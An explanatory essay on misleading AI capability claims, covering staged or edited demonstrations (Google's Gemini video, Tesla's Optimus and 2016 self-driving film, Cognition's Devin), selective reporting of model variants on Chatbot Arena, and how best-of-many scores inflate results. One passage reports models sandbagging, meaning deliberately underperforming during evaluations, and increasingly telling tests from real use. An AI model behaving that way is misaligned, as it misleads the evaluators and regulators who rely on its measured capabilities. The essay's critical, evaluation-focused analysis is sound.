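# Standards against misleading AI capability demonstrations and selectively reported results

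## What an AI capability claim is and who relies on it

An AI capability claim is any statement, picture, video or score that tells an audience what an AI system can or cannot do. Most of the claims that matter come from developers, the companies that build the systems, who tend to make them all at once on the day a new model goes on sale. A typical launch post from a leading developer is Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which reports that the company's models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (rewrote it so that a computer can check every step) in 30 hours. The post then covers performance and safety.

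### Demonstrations, scores and safety reports

In a demonstration, a developer shows a system at work, live or recorded, as evidence of what it can do. The developer picks the task, arranges the setting, runs the system and keeps the recording. Each attempt is a take, whether or not anyone outside the company sees it. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a robot-control model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The launch video shows robots screwing in a lightbulb and tying up a garbage bag, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*.

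Footage like this is good evidence that the robot did the task once, provided that nobody was controlling it from a distance (teleoperation) and that the editing was honest. It is poor evidence of how often the robot succeeds. To its credit, Google also published success rates. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's own figures for one humanoid robot, which screwed in a bulb in 36 percent of attempts, tied a trash bag in 44 percent, and unscrewed a bulb in 92 percent. If attempts are independent, a robot with a 36 percent success rate has a 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89 percent, chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. A film crew that can record several attempts would therefore very probably get the same footage whether the true rate was 36 percent or 96 percent.

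Written accounts of a single feat, like the black-hole problems, have the same limit. It matters less for a theorem, which needs proving only once and which anyone with the formal proof can check, than for a kitchen robot, which has to succeed every day.

The second form of claim is a score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) uses a common definition: one or more datasets, with answers that the makers have marked as right or wrong, plus a rule for turning a system's responses into a number. Terminal-Bench, for example, is a set of programming tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. The developer runs the model through the tasks, counts the successes and publishes the percentage, usually in a table next to rival models' scores.

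A score records how one system did on one set of tasks under one set of conditions. Readers generally take it to mean something broader, such as that the system is "good at programming" or "good at mathematics", but that inference is weaker than it looks. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI tests, points out that testers treat scores as measurements of a capability without defining "capability". Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or no definition at all.

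The third form is the safety report, which developers usually publish as a system card or model card. Staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, check how well the safeguards hold, and write a conclusion about the risk. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) goes through one such card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, with headings that include biological threats, cyberattacks, autonomy, misuse in influence campaigns, and a report on the model's capabilities from METR, an outside evaluator. Much of a safety report consists of claims about what a system cannot or will not do, which are also capability claims.

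### How testers get a number out of a model

Four more terms come up whenever people argue about a score.

A prompt is the input that a system responds to, such as a mathematics question followed by an instruction to answer with a single number. Small changes in its wording can change the result.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an external calculator, which improves a model's performance in mathematics without changing the model. R&D World (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 83.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own scaffold for programming, so the score reflects the model and the scaffold together.

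Elicitation is the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance on a test, through prompts, tools, extra computing or repeated attempts. One simple method is to show the model five solved examples before each question. Two testers can describe their method in the same words and still get different results. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) recount in *GardenBench* that Google reported 71.8 percent for a Gemini model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with five solved examples, while outside researchers who also used five got 65.22 percent. The rule for counting repeated attempts matters even more. They also cite an experiment in which an AI agent scored 60 percent on a single run but 25 percent when it had to succeed consistently over eight runs.

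A variant is one of several versions of a model that a developer tests before choosing which to release or report. Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025, is a clear example. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in Branford and Kraft). Versions that share an underlying model can also score differently. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 with strong safeguards, and sells Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, to approved customers. R&D World gives Mythos 5 a score of 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 a score of 84.3, because a safety filter sometimes switches Fable's task to an older, weaker model partway through. A Fable customer who relied on the Mythos score would overestimate Fable's by 3.7 points.

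### Why the developer knows more than the audience

The developer sees every take, variant and test, including the ones that went badly, and decides what to publish. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues point out that developers write their own model cards, choose which benchmark results to include, and sometimes build the benchmark as well, as Anthropic did with BioMysteryBench, a biology test it used to evaluate Claude Fable 5. Bengio and colleagues describe the same gap between what developers and policymakers know. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and much of this stays inside the company.

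Outsiders can repeat some tests, but doing so can be expensive. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues put the cost of running nine models once through nine benchmarks at $40,000, and the cost of testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, at $26,000. Most individuals and many university groups cannot afford that, but a bank or a ministry can. Money is probably a smaller obstacle than how little a repeated test reveals. It shows how the released model does on that test, but nothing about the abandoned variants, the benchmarks that the developer left out of the table, or the discarded takes of a demonstration.

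Some of this silence is legitimate. Companies have trade secrets to protect and security reasons to withhold certain details, and no launch post could show everything. Selective reporting is the narrower practice of publishing some results and withholding others because of how they came out.

### Who relies on the claims

Buyers have to decide which model to pay for and whether to trust it with a particular job. They range from a person choosing a subscription to a hospital choosing a system for its wards. They need to know whether the evidence covers their own use, and a headline score often doesn't show this. *BenchBrowser* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants a model to write programming functions. The available tests lean heavily towards Python, and models rank differently on different parts of the tests. A firm that programs in Java could therefore choose a model poorly suited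 to its work even if it reads the score correctly.

Investors use capability claims to decide whether to put money into a developer and at what price. Their returns depend on the developer's future performance, so they are swayed by comparative claims, such as that the developer is ahead of a rival or improving faster than last year.

Journalists decide quickly what to report and how strongly to put it. Franzen (2026) published *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* within an hour of the announcement and called the results "nothing short of impressive". Unless the developer has given early access, a reporter working that fast can do little more than repeat the developer's figures. This matters because many people see a score only in a headline. Branford and Kraft cite a 2023 Forbes article reporting that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, beat 90 percent of lawyers who try to pass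 the bar exam. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues note that the exam does not reflect the everyday tasks of legal professionals.

Legislators and regulators decide whether AI needs new rules and at what level of capability those rules should apply. Bengio and colleagues say these policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early on thin evidence may produce useless or harmful rules, while waiting may leave people unprotected. An inflated capability claim can lead them to act too early, and a reassuring safety report can lead them to wait too long.

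Safety researchers use capability claims to decide which dangers to work on, whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and when to raise an alarm. They are the audience best able to check a claim, but outside researchers mostly cannot examine leading companies' internal systems, which Bengio and colleagues note are more capable than anything those companies sell.

### Four ways a claim can go wrong

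People tend to call all bad claims "misleading", which lumps together four different faults.

A claim may simply be false, as when a developer says a system does something it does not do or reports a number that no test produced. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) starts its advice on AI marketing with this fault, telling companies not to claim that a product uses AI when it does not. Proving that a claim is false requires little more than comparing it with the facts.

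A true statement may create a false impression. The usual example among demonstrations is Google's 2023 video of its Gemini model, which looked like a live spoken conversation, though Google had made it from still images and typed prompts. On the most common form of the problem, the ASA advises that an advertisement is likely to mislead if it does not make clear that a claim holds only for certain users or in certain circumstances. Among reported scores, "state of the art" is the phrase that needs scrutiny. Oh (2026), in *Position*, looked at ten benchmarks from public leaderboards and asked whether the top model met three conditions a reader would assume: that it led by a worthwhile margin, led on most of the tasks, and stayed in front after the removal of a dataset. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, at least one of these conditions failed, so a true claim to the highest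 average score did not establish that the model was better.

A true result can mislead if the developer chose it from many. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran their benchmark every day for two weeks in August 2026 and found that the three best models kept swapping places. A developer that ran such a test daily and published only its best day would report a real score, but the audience would overestimate the model. Reporting only the best of several model variants has the same effect. Developers have tested variants privately on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote on answers, before choosing one to publish. Readers can't detect this selection from the published score and would need a record of all the attempts.

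Outsiders cannot check some results. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that humanoid robots running its newer model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, had sorted car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), observed that the company had not disclosed the number of trials, the length of the task or the pace of the line. The number of trials matters because 24 successes out of 25 would mean the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 80 to nearly 100 percent, while 960 out of 1,000 would narrow that to between roughly 95 and 97. Limited access to a model can also prevent outside checks. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of the test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Google's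 figure may be right, and Anthropic had a safety reason for its filters, but the audience still has to take the results on trust.

One case can involve several of these faults. If LeCun's account is right, each Llama 4 score was accurate for the model tested, but the team had picked that model for that test, and the table gave the impression that a single model had produced all the scores.

Capability claims can err by overstating or understating what a model can do. Errors in launch posts usually overstate ability. In a safety report, a low score is often the flattering result, and the easiest way to get one is to try less hard, with fewer attempts, a poorer scaffold or a careless prompt. Weak elicitation thus understates risk even when every statement in the report is true. Sometimes the model itself causes the understatement. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models sandbagged,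 performing below their real ability during evaluations, and add that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use. A safety warning can also serve as promotion, since a statement that a new model is alarmingly good at breaking into computers advertises its skill.

### Why compare AI claims with drug promotion

Medicine advertising is a useful model for AI capability claims because the parties are in very similar positions. In both cases, the seller runs the tests, the buyer cannot repeat them, and errors can injure people. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which AI models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses in real use. Governments have long policed drug claims under these conditions, but their drug rules do not govern claims about AI models in general, and any AI rule based on them is a proposal.

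The main difference is that a regulator reviews the evidence for a drug and approves it for stated uses before it is sold. Anyone who later doubts an advertisement can compare it with those uses and the trial results. An AI model usually reaches the market without any such approval, and people use it for thousands of purposes that nobody listed. There are partial exceptions, such as the European Union's AI Act, which Branford and Kraft say makes the sale of "high-risk" systems depend on tests of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management elsewhere was still voluntary. So before a regulator could compare most AI claims with an approved statement of uses and limits, someone would have to write one.

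## How to check a demonstration

Misleading demonstrations usually show real footage that leads viewers to make wrong assumptions, for instance that the robot moves as fast as it appears to or that nobody was steering it. Viewers can check such assumptions by asking seven questions. A careful viewer can sometimes answer the first few from the footage alone, but the later ones usually require an answer from the developer. If the developer doesn't answer, that is a reason to discount the claim.

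### Is it one continuous take?

A cut in a video can hide a failure, a long wait, or a person stepping in to help. It also makes a hard task much easier to film. Suppose a robot needs five steps to make a cup of coffee and manages each step half the time. It will complete all five in a row in about 3 percent of attempts (0.5⁵), so a crew filming continuously would need 32 attempts on average. A crew that can cut between steps needs only about two tries at each step, and the two films could look much the same.

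Obvious signs of editing include changes of camera angle, objects that shift between shots, and clocks or shadows that jump. None of these proves a fault, since most films have cuts, but an uncut recording is better evidence. Some companies now advertise that their videos are uncut. When the robot maker Figure released a video in March 2024, its co-founder Brett Adcock said the company had shot it continuously, at normal speed and without teleoperation, according to Gizmodo's *Robot Makers Try to Reassure Public They’re Legit*.

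### At what speed is it playing?

Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, advises viewers to check a video's playback speed (*The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, Ars Technica, June 2026). Robots that handle objects are usually slow, partly for safety, and companies often speed up the film. They sometimes disclose a speed of two or four times normal. A ten-minute task shown at eight times normal speed lasts 75 seconds, and a viewer who misses the label may think the robot is about as quick as a person.

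If a film has no label giving its playback speed, the best check is to look at anything else in the frame that moves at a familiar pace, such as people walking past, liquid pouring or an object falling. Missing sound is a weaker clue that the film has been sped up. Multiplying the running time by the playback speed gives the real duration, or a minimum if the film has cuts.

### Who or what controlled the system?

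A robot can follow a fixed script, act autonomously, or be teleoperated. The robotics expert Christian Hubicki discussed these three modes for The NESS's *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024). The three can look identical on film. Roboticists complained about this long before the current wave of humanoids. For example, a writer at the robotics site Hizook pointed to a video of Stanford's PR1 robot with no indication that a person was controlling it throughout.

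Most of the recent cases involve Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. In January 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted a video of it folding a shirt. Viewers noticed the hand of the person operating the robot slipping into the edge of the frame. That October, at an event near Los Angeles called "We, Robot", Optimus robots poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests who included investors and Wall Street analysts. Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that employees elsewhere oversaw many of these exchanges, although the robots walked without outside control. In one guest's video, a robot bartender apparently told people that a human was assisting it. Musk told webcast viewers that Optimus would be able to babysit and mow the lawn, but he did not mention the human assistance. Gene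 Munster, an investor who attended, later wrote that he had been "fooled".

The October event was live, so the audience saw it at true speed and without cuts, but it still misled some of them.

Patel advises treating a robot as possibly teleoperated unless the company or a research paper explicitly describes it as completely autonomous, which seems the right default. Humanoid.guide's *Robotics Summit Report Flags Humanoid Teleoperation Limits* reports that a humanoid called Neo at a robotics summit turned out to have a person steering it from the side, and that Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense said most humanoids on show are either teleoperated or limited to very specific paths and chores.

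Some companies responded to the shirt-folding episode by labelling their videos. In 2024 the Chinese firm Astribot put "no teleoperation" in the corner of the screen, and Canada's Sanctuary AI added a notice that its robot was autonomous. These labels help, but a robot that isn't teleoperated may still be following a fixed script, and the viewer still has to trust the company. After the October event, Tesla released a sped-up video of Optimus and said the robot was autonomous. Gizmodo pointed out that viewers had only Tesla's word for this, and that the company had not explained a tether attached to the robot.

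Clues from the footage can also mislead a sceptic. In December 2025 a Tesla Optimus robot handing out water bottles in Miami raised both hands to its head and fell backwards, and people online speculated that a hidden operator had just taken off a headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, reports that nobody outside the company knows what happened. Tesla has trained its robots with workers wearing headsets and motion-capture suits, so the robot could conceivably have learned the gesture in training. Two months earlier Musk had said that AI, not an operator, controlled Optimus in its martial-arts displays. The Miami fall is a reason to ask Tesla for evidence, but it does not show that his statement was false.

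### What input did the system really receive?

The answers in a demonstration video can all come from the system even if the questions the audience hears differ from the ones the system received. The best-documented case is Google's video for its Gemini model, released on 6 December 2023. In it, a person draws a duck, shuffles cups and lays out a map while talking to a model that seems to watch, listen and reply in real time. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared the video, saying that the best way to understand Gemini's capabilities was "to see them in action", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*. The video had 1.6 million views when the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

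Google's staff filmed the hands, then gave Gemini still images from the footage and typed prompts, not video or speech. They then picked the best exchanges and joined them with a synthetic voice, according to the trade magazine Assembly. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, was the first to report the discrepancy, though Google had published many of the real prompts itself on the day of the launch. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023) sets out those prompts, which differ a good deal from what the video shows.

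In the video, a hand silently makes three gestures and Gemini names the game as rock, paper, scissors. Chen reports that Gemini interpreted a picture of the fist alone as a person knocking on a door. It named the game when given all three pictures together and a hint that they showed a game. For the cup trick, Chen's team described the starting positions in writing, devised a format for recording where the ball was, and worked through two swaps as examples before asking about a third. Chen adds that Gemini did not always track the ball correctly and sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped.

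The BBC found similar gaps elsewhere. Gemini appears to invent a geography game, but the typed instructions already described the game and included examples of a right and a wrong answer. It also appears to hear a toy duck squeak and work out what the duck is made of, but the information about the squeak came from a prompt.

The law firm Kelley Drye noted where the video's two disclaimers appeared. Text at the start read "Sequences shortened throughout." The second disclaimer was in the description below the video, hidden until the viewer clicked "more", and stated that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity", latency being the wait before an answer. A link beside it led to Chen's post. The disclaimers covered length and speed but didn't mention still images or typing, so a viewer who read both would still have believed that Gemini was responding to speech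 and live video. The speed of the replies was a better clue for specialists, because analysing live video took so much computing at the time that instant answers looked implausible.

The National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body for American advertising, took up the video as part of its routine monitoring. It asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video prompts, and how quickly. The inquiry ended in September 2024 without a review of the claims on their merits, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024). Google agreed to unlist the standalone video, which would remove it from search results, and not to post it on other channels, but kept it available alongside the blog post.

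Some later commentary reads as though NAD had found the video misleading. Mon writes in *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True* that NAD "suggested" that the on-screen disclosure was not enough. The confusion may come from NAD's promise to treat the claims, for compliance purposes, as if it had recommended that Google drop them. Kelley Drye, where Mon is a partner, was more careful in its own note, published the day after the announcement. The firm offered "educated guesses" about NAD's thinking and acknowledged that there was no specific guidance. It would be a mistake to cite the case as a finding that the video misled people.

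Software agents carry out whole jobs on a computer, and a developer can trim the job description an agent is given. When the start-up Cognition launched its agent Devin in March 2024, it claimed that Devin had "completed real jobs on Upwork", a freelancing site, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*. One video showed Devin working on a job for which the client had asked for detailed instructions for running existing models on a rented Amazon server. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition gave Devin only the opening sentence of the job description, which left out the request for instructions, and told it to figure out the rest.

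Devin also fixed an error in a file it had created, which made it look as if it had found a mistake in the client's files. Devin took many hours, while the software engineer Carl Brown, who hosts the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, did what the client had actually asked for in about 30 minutes. Futurism's *Blame Devin* reports that Brown still found Devin's work "kind of impressive". But the task Devin completed was not the one the client had posted. Critics established this by comparing the client's original posting with what Cognition had given Devin, which viewers cannot do if they get only a summary of the input.

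### How many takes did it need?

The MIT Communication Lab, which advises engineers on presenting their work, tells them that a video removes the possibility of failure because they can use a successful run. That is not dishonest, but the clip's value as evidence depends on how many unsuccessful runs came before it.

The calculation for Google's lightbulb robot works for any system. If each independent take succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* takes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A robot that succeeds 20 percent of the time has about an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten takes. Even a robot that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance of at least one success in 45 takes, or seven and a half hours of filming at ten minutes per take. Real takes aren't quite independent. A crew that moves the lamp or swaps the cup after each failure will get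 its footage sooner, and a robot that fails for the same reason every time may never succeed.

The footage almost never reveals the number of takes, and that information can take a long time to come out, as it did with Tesla's 2016 self-driving video. The nearly four-minute video shows a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. It opens with the claim that the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons and that "The car is driving itself." Musk promoted it on Twitter with the words "no human input at all".

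In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified that drivers had taken control during test runs, and that a car had crashed into a fence in Tesla's parking lot while trying to park itself (*Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters story carried by KSL). *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?* (Carpenter, 2023) points out that neither the video nor Musk's public comments mentioned these failures. The New York Times had reported the crash in 2021, five years after the video came out, citing anonymous sources, but a Tesla employee confirmed the crash only because of a lawsuit over a fatal accident.

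A developer can state how often its robot fails. If it doesn't, it can still show some of the failures. Ackerman's *Tips for Making a Good Robot Video* suggests ending with about 15 seconds of the robot getting things wrong. Outtakes show viewers that the robot fails, but not how often. A live audience sees every attempt made that day, including failures that an editor would normally remove, such as Optimus's fall in Miami.

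### Did someone prepare the setting?

Elluswamy also testified that the car in the 2016 film used a 3D map of a route chosen in advance. Completing a mapped route does not show that a car can drive an unmapped one, which is what "Tesla drives itself" would suggest to most people.

Developers can prepare a household robot for a demonstration by having it practise in the same kitchen with the same cup until it succeeds. Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any room is much harder than doing a backflip in a stage demonstration. Audiences tend to assume the backflip is harder. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, argues in the same article that people who see a human-shaped robot dance assume it can do everything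 else a human dancer can.

Help can also come from equipment outside the frame. The Hizook article describes small flying robots from the University of Pennsylvania that flew in formation using external cameras to track their positions. The researchers mentioned the cameras in one video but not in the formation-flying one, and the writer thought many viewers would not realise the difference. Possible signs of outside help include cables, cameras on stands, markers stuck to objects, and the same room appearing in every video a company releases.

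A developer can also prepare a software demonstration by choosing the task. The engineer Devansh noticed the words "road damage" in the Upwork search box in Cognition's video, which suggests that the company had searched for a particular kind of job. 80 Level observes that picking examples for promotional material is not unusual. Still, viewers learn little from a chosen example about how the software would handle other jobs. Demonstrations are strongest when somebody outside the company picks the task or the room.

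### Can users get the version on show?

When a lawyer asked Elluswamy whether the 2016 film showed the performance of the system in cars then on sale, he answered, "It does not." Viewers of Google's Gemini video faced a similar problem. TechCrunch complained that Google had not stated which version of the model the video showed. According to Assembly, it was Gemini Ultra, the most capable version, which Google did not plan to release until the following year. Robison (2023) explains in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* that people who tried Google's chatbot Bard after seeing the video got the weaker Gemini Pro.

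To check this, a viewer needs the exact name of the version, its release date and any setting or subscription it requires. A vague answer can also be expensive for the developer. In September 2024, Apple advertised a set of AI features as "available now" before some of them were. NAD ruled against Apple on that claim. In May 2026, the plaintiffs in a class action over the same issue asked a judge to approve a $250 million settlement.

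Once a product is on sale, outsiders can test it themselves. Answer.AI, a company that regularly tries out AI tools for programmers, gave the released Devin 20 tasks and published the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin succeeded at three, failed at 14 and had inconclusive results on the other three. The team could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, and some that resembled its early successes failed. Twenty tasks from one company is a small sample, and the product tested is now nearly two years old. But Cognition had announced at the launch that Devin could resolve 13.86 percent of a set of real programming problems, and Answer.AI's result was much closer to that figure than to the impression the launch video gave. Anyone who gave the figure more weight than the video would have had a fair idea of what to expect.

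### What a success rate adds, and what it leaves out

Levine thinks only large-scale quantitative evaluations in real settings can measure what a robot can do. A success rate is a big improvement on a clip because it includes the failures, but it still needs questioning. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) says that even research papers often give a success rate with little about the conditions, the number of trials, what counted as success, or how the robot failed.

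In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a 96 percent success rate for humanoids packing car parts at Mercedes-Benz. The figure comes from a real production line, which counts strongly in its favour. However, the number of trials is undisclosed, and the figure does not show what happened in the other 4 percent. At a hypothetical 60 parts an hour (Google did not give the pace), a robot would fail two or three times an hour. That might be tolerable if the robot noticed and tried again, but much less so if a worker had to stop the line each time. The figure also does not show whether a part that the robot dropped and then picked up counted as a success.

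In the same month the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Artificial Analysis reported the number of trials and did not build the model, but the total does not show how the successes were distributed across the tasks. A model that always succeeded at six tasks and almost never at the other four would score about the same as one that succeeded 60 percent of the time at every task, but only the first would be dependable at any of them. Success in a simulation may also not carry over to a real robot with worn joints on a slippery floor.

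### When the developers' reply holds

Editing a demonstration is normal, as developers often point out when criticised, but it can mislead when it changes something the demonstration claims to show. Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president responsible for Bard, called the Gemini video "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real and Google had only shortened parts of it. Ackerman, who has watched tens of thousands of robot videos as a journalist, tells researchers that a good video shows the most interesting parts and needn't be complete, though he also wants the video itself to make clear any help the robot received. Cutting a pause does no harm in a video about whether a model can recognise a drawing, but in a video of a live conversation it misrepresents how quickly the model responds, which is part of the claim.

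Hsiao's defence does not address the main objection, which was about the input. Google told the BBC that the voiceover came directly from the written prompts. But TechCrunch compared the video with the blog post and found that the video's question about the order of the planets left out a hint to consider their distance from the sun. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind later published a version that worked without that hint, although the prompt described Gemini as an expert on planets.

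The other common reply is that a demonstration shows what is possible. Elluswamy testified that the purpose of Tesla's film was "to portray what was possible to build into the system", and Vinyals described the Gemini video as an illustration of what products built with the model could look like. One honest success does prove that something is possible, which may be all anyone wants to know in research. But the argument works only if the system actually did what the film shows and the audience knows the conditions. Tesla's film met only part of this test, because viewers did not know about the map and the text said in the present tense that the car was driving itself. The Gemini video failed the test because the model had never held the conversation shown.

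A video of something a company hopes to build is a forecast, and TechCrunch thought nobody would have objected if Google had opened its Gemini video by calling it a stylised representation. The forecast proved fairly accurate. In 2024, Google's *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents* announced prototype agents that process live video and speech together. But that didn't help a programmer choosing a model in December 2023, who needed to know what Gemini could do that month.

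## How to find results that were left out

A developer can test ten versions of a model and publish only the best score. It also chooses which benchmarks to put in the launch table and which attempts to count. Outsiders can often spot a missing benchmark by comparing tables. A discarded version is much harder to find because it may never have had a public name, and outsiders usually learn of discarded attempts only if the developer reports them.

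### Which variant did the developer submit?

Most of what outsiders know about hidden variants comes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard (now called Arena). A user types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the user picks the better reply. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, turns these votes into scores. A model that scores *d* points above another should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time, and a 17-point lead about 52 percent.

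*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined several sets of Arena data covering 2 million of these contests, 243 models and 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, which builds models and competes on the leaderboard, or for its research arm. The team started looking into Arena because it thought the site was showing one of its own models to users too rarely. They disclose all this, and it is a reason to read their interpretation with care, though much of the evidence can be judged separately from that interpretation.

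Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. The team collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. The answers linked 27 models to Meta, all tested in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43.

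This method is clever but gives only an estimate, because models are not reliable about their own origins. Several entries that the team attributed to LMArena answered that they were ChatGPT. The three months also included Meta's busiest period, so the count probably makes Meta look more unusual than it was. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that LMArena confirmed it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, as it had helped many other developers, but this does not confirm the count.

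Singh and colleagues showed that Meta could choose the best of 27 private scores, but they could not measure how much Meta gained from this because they never saw the scores.

In early April 2025, a Llama 4 model called Maverick jumped to second place on Arena. Users who tried it were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which differed from the one users could get. Outsiders could detect the problem because they could try the released model and compare it with its ranking. Anyone can check for this kind of mismatch by comparing the exact version name beside a score with the name on the price list.

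Quick changes at the top of a leaderboard are weaker, circumstantial evidence that a developer tested variants it didn't report. A Google model took first place on Arena on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model took the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a developer is unlikely to take the lead twice in one week unless it is testing several variants at the same time.

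### How much does picking the best inflate a score?

Any test score is the model's true level plus some luck, such as which questions came up or which users voted. The standard error measures the typical size of that luck. A single score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of several scores is probably too high because of good luck.

If ten variants are equally good and their random errors are independent, each has a 7 percent chance of scoring more than 1.5 standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50 percent. On average, the highest of the ten scores is about 1.5 standard errors too high, and the highest of 27 would be about 2.0 too high. The inflation grows slowly after that. An Arena score has a standard error of about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, which gives the following figures.

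| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In Arena points after 3,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

These numbers are much smaller than the one that made headlines. In April 2025, Singh and colleagues reported a simulation in which testing just ten variants added about 100 points. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the team had picked arbitrarily, and that this width determined the whole result. The objection had merit. In the May revision, the team simulated votes instead of drawing scores from a curve, and got about 50 points for 20 variants. This result replaced the 100-point figure, which still appears in a summary box in the revised paper.

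LMArena estimated about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For identical variants, Singh and colleagues now estimate about 18, using an approximation that overestimates the figure. The exact calculation gives 14, so the two sides hardly disagree about the effect of luck alone.

They disagree about variants that really differ. The operators argue in their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation fails to separate picking a lucky score from picking a better model, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the variants' true levels have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, the winner would score about 47 points above the family's average. By the same mathematics, about 43 of those points would be a real advantage and about 4 would be luck.

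So LMArena is right that most of a large gain would reflect users' real preference for the winning variant. A customer who can buy that variant has little reason to complain. But the defence fails if the developer sells a different variant, as Meta did. It also fails for an investor who uses the leaderboard to judge which company is better at building models. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models that entered several variants ranked above a stronger family that entered one.

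The winning variant may also be better at Arena's prompts without being better in general. Each private variant collects users' prompts for its developer, and the team's own share of prompts rose from 5.9 percent with one variant to 19.4 percent with three. When the team trained a model partly on Arena data, its win rate against a rival rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from Arena. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5 to 65.9. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human voters, so the result is weak evidence about Arena itself. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but it would still be surprising if training on Arena's prompts gave no advantage with Arena's voters.

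#### The live test

Simulations depend on their assumptions, so the team also ran a test on LMArena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without disclosing that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

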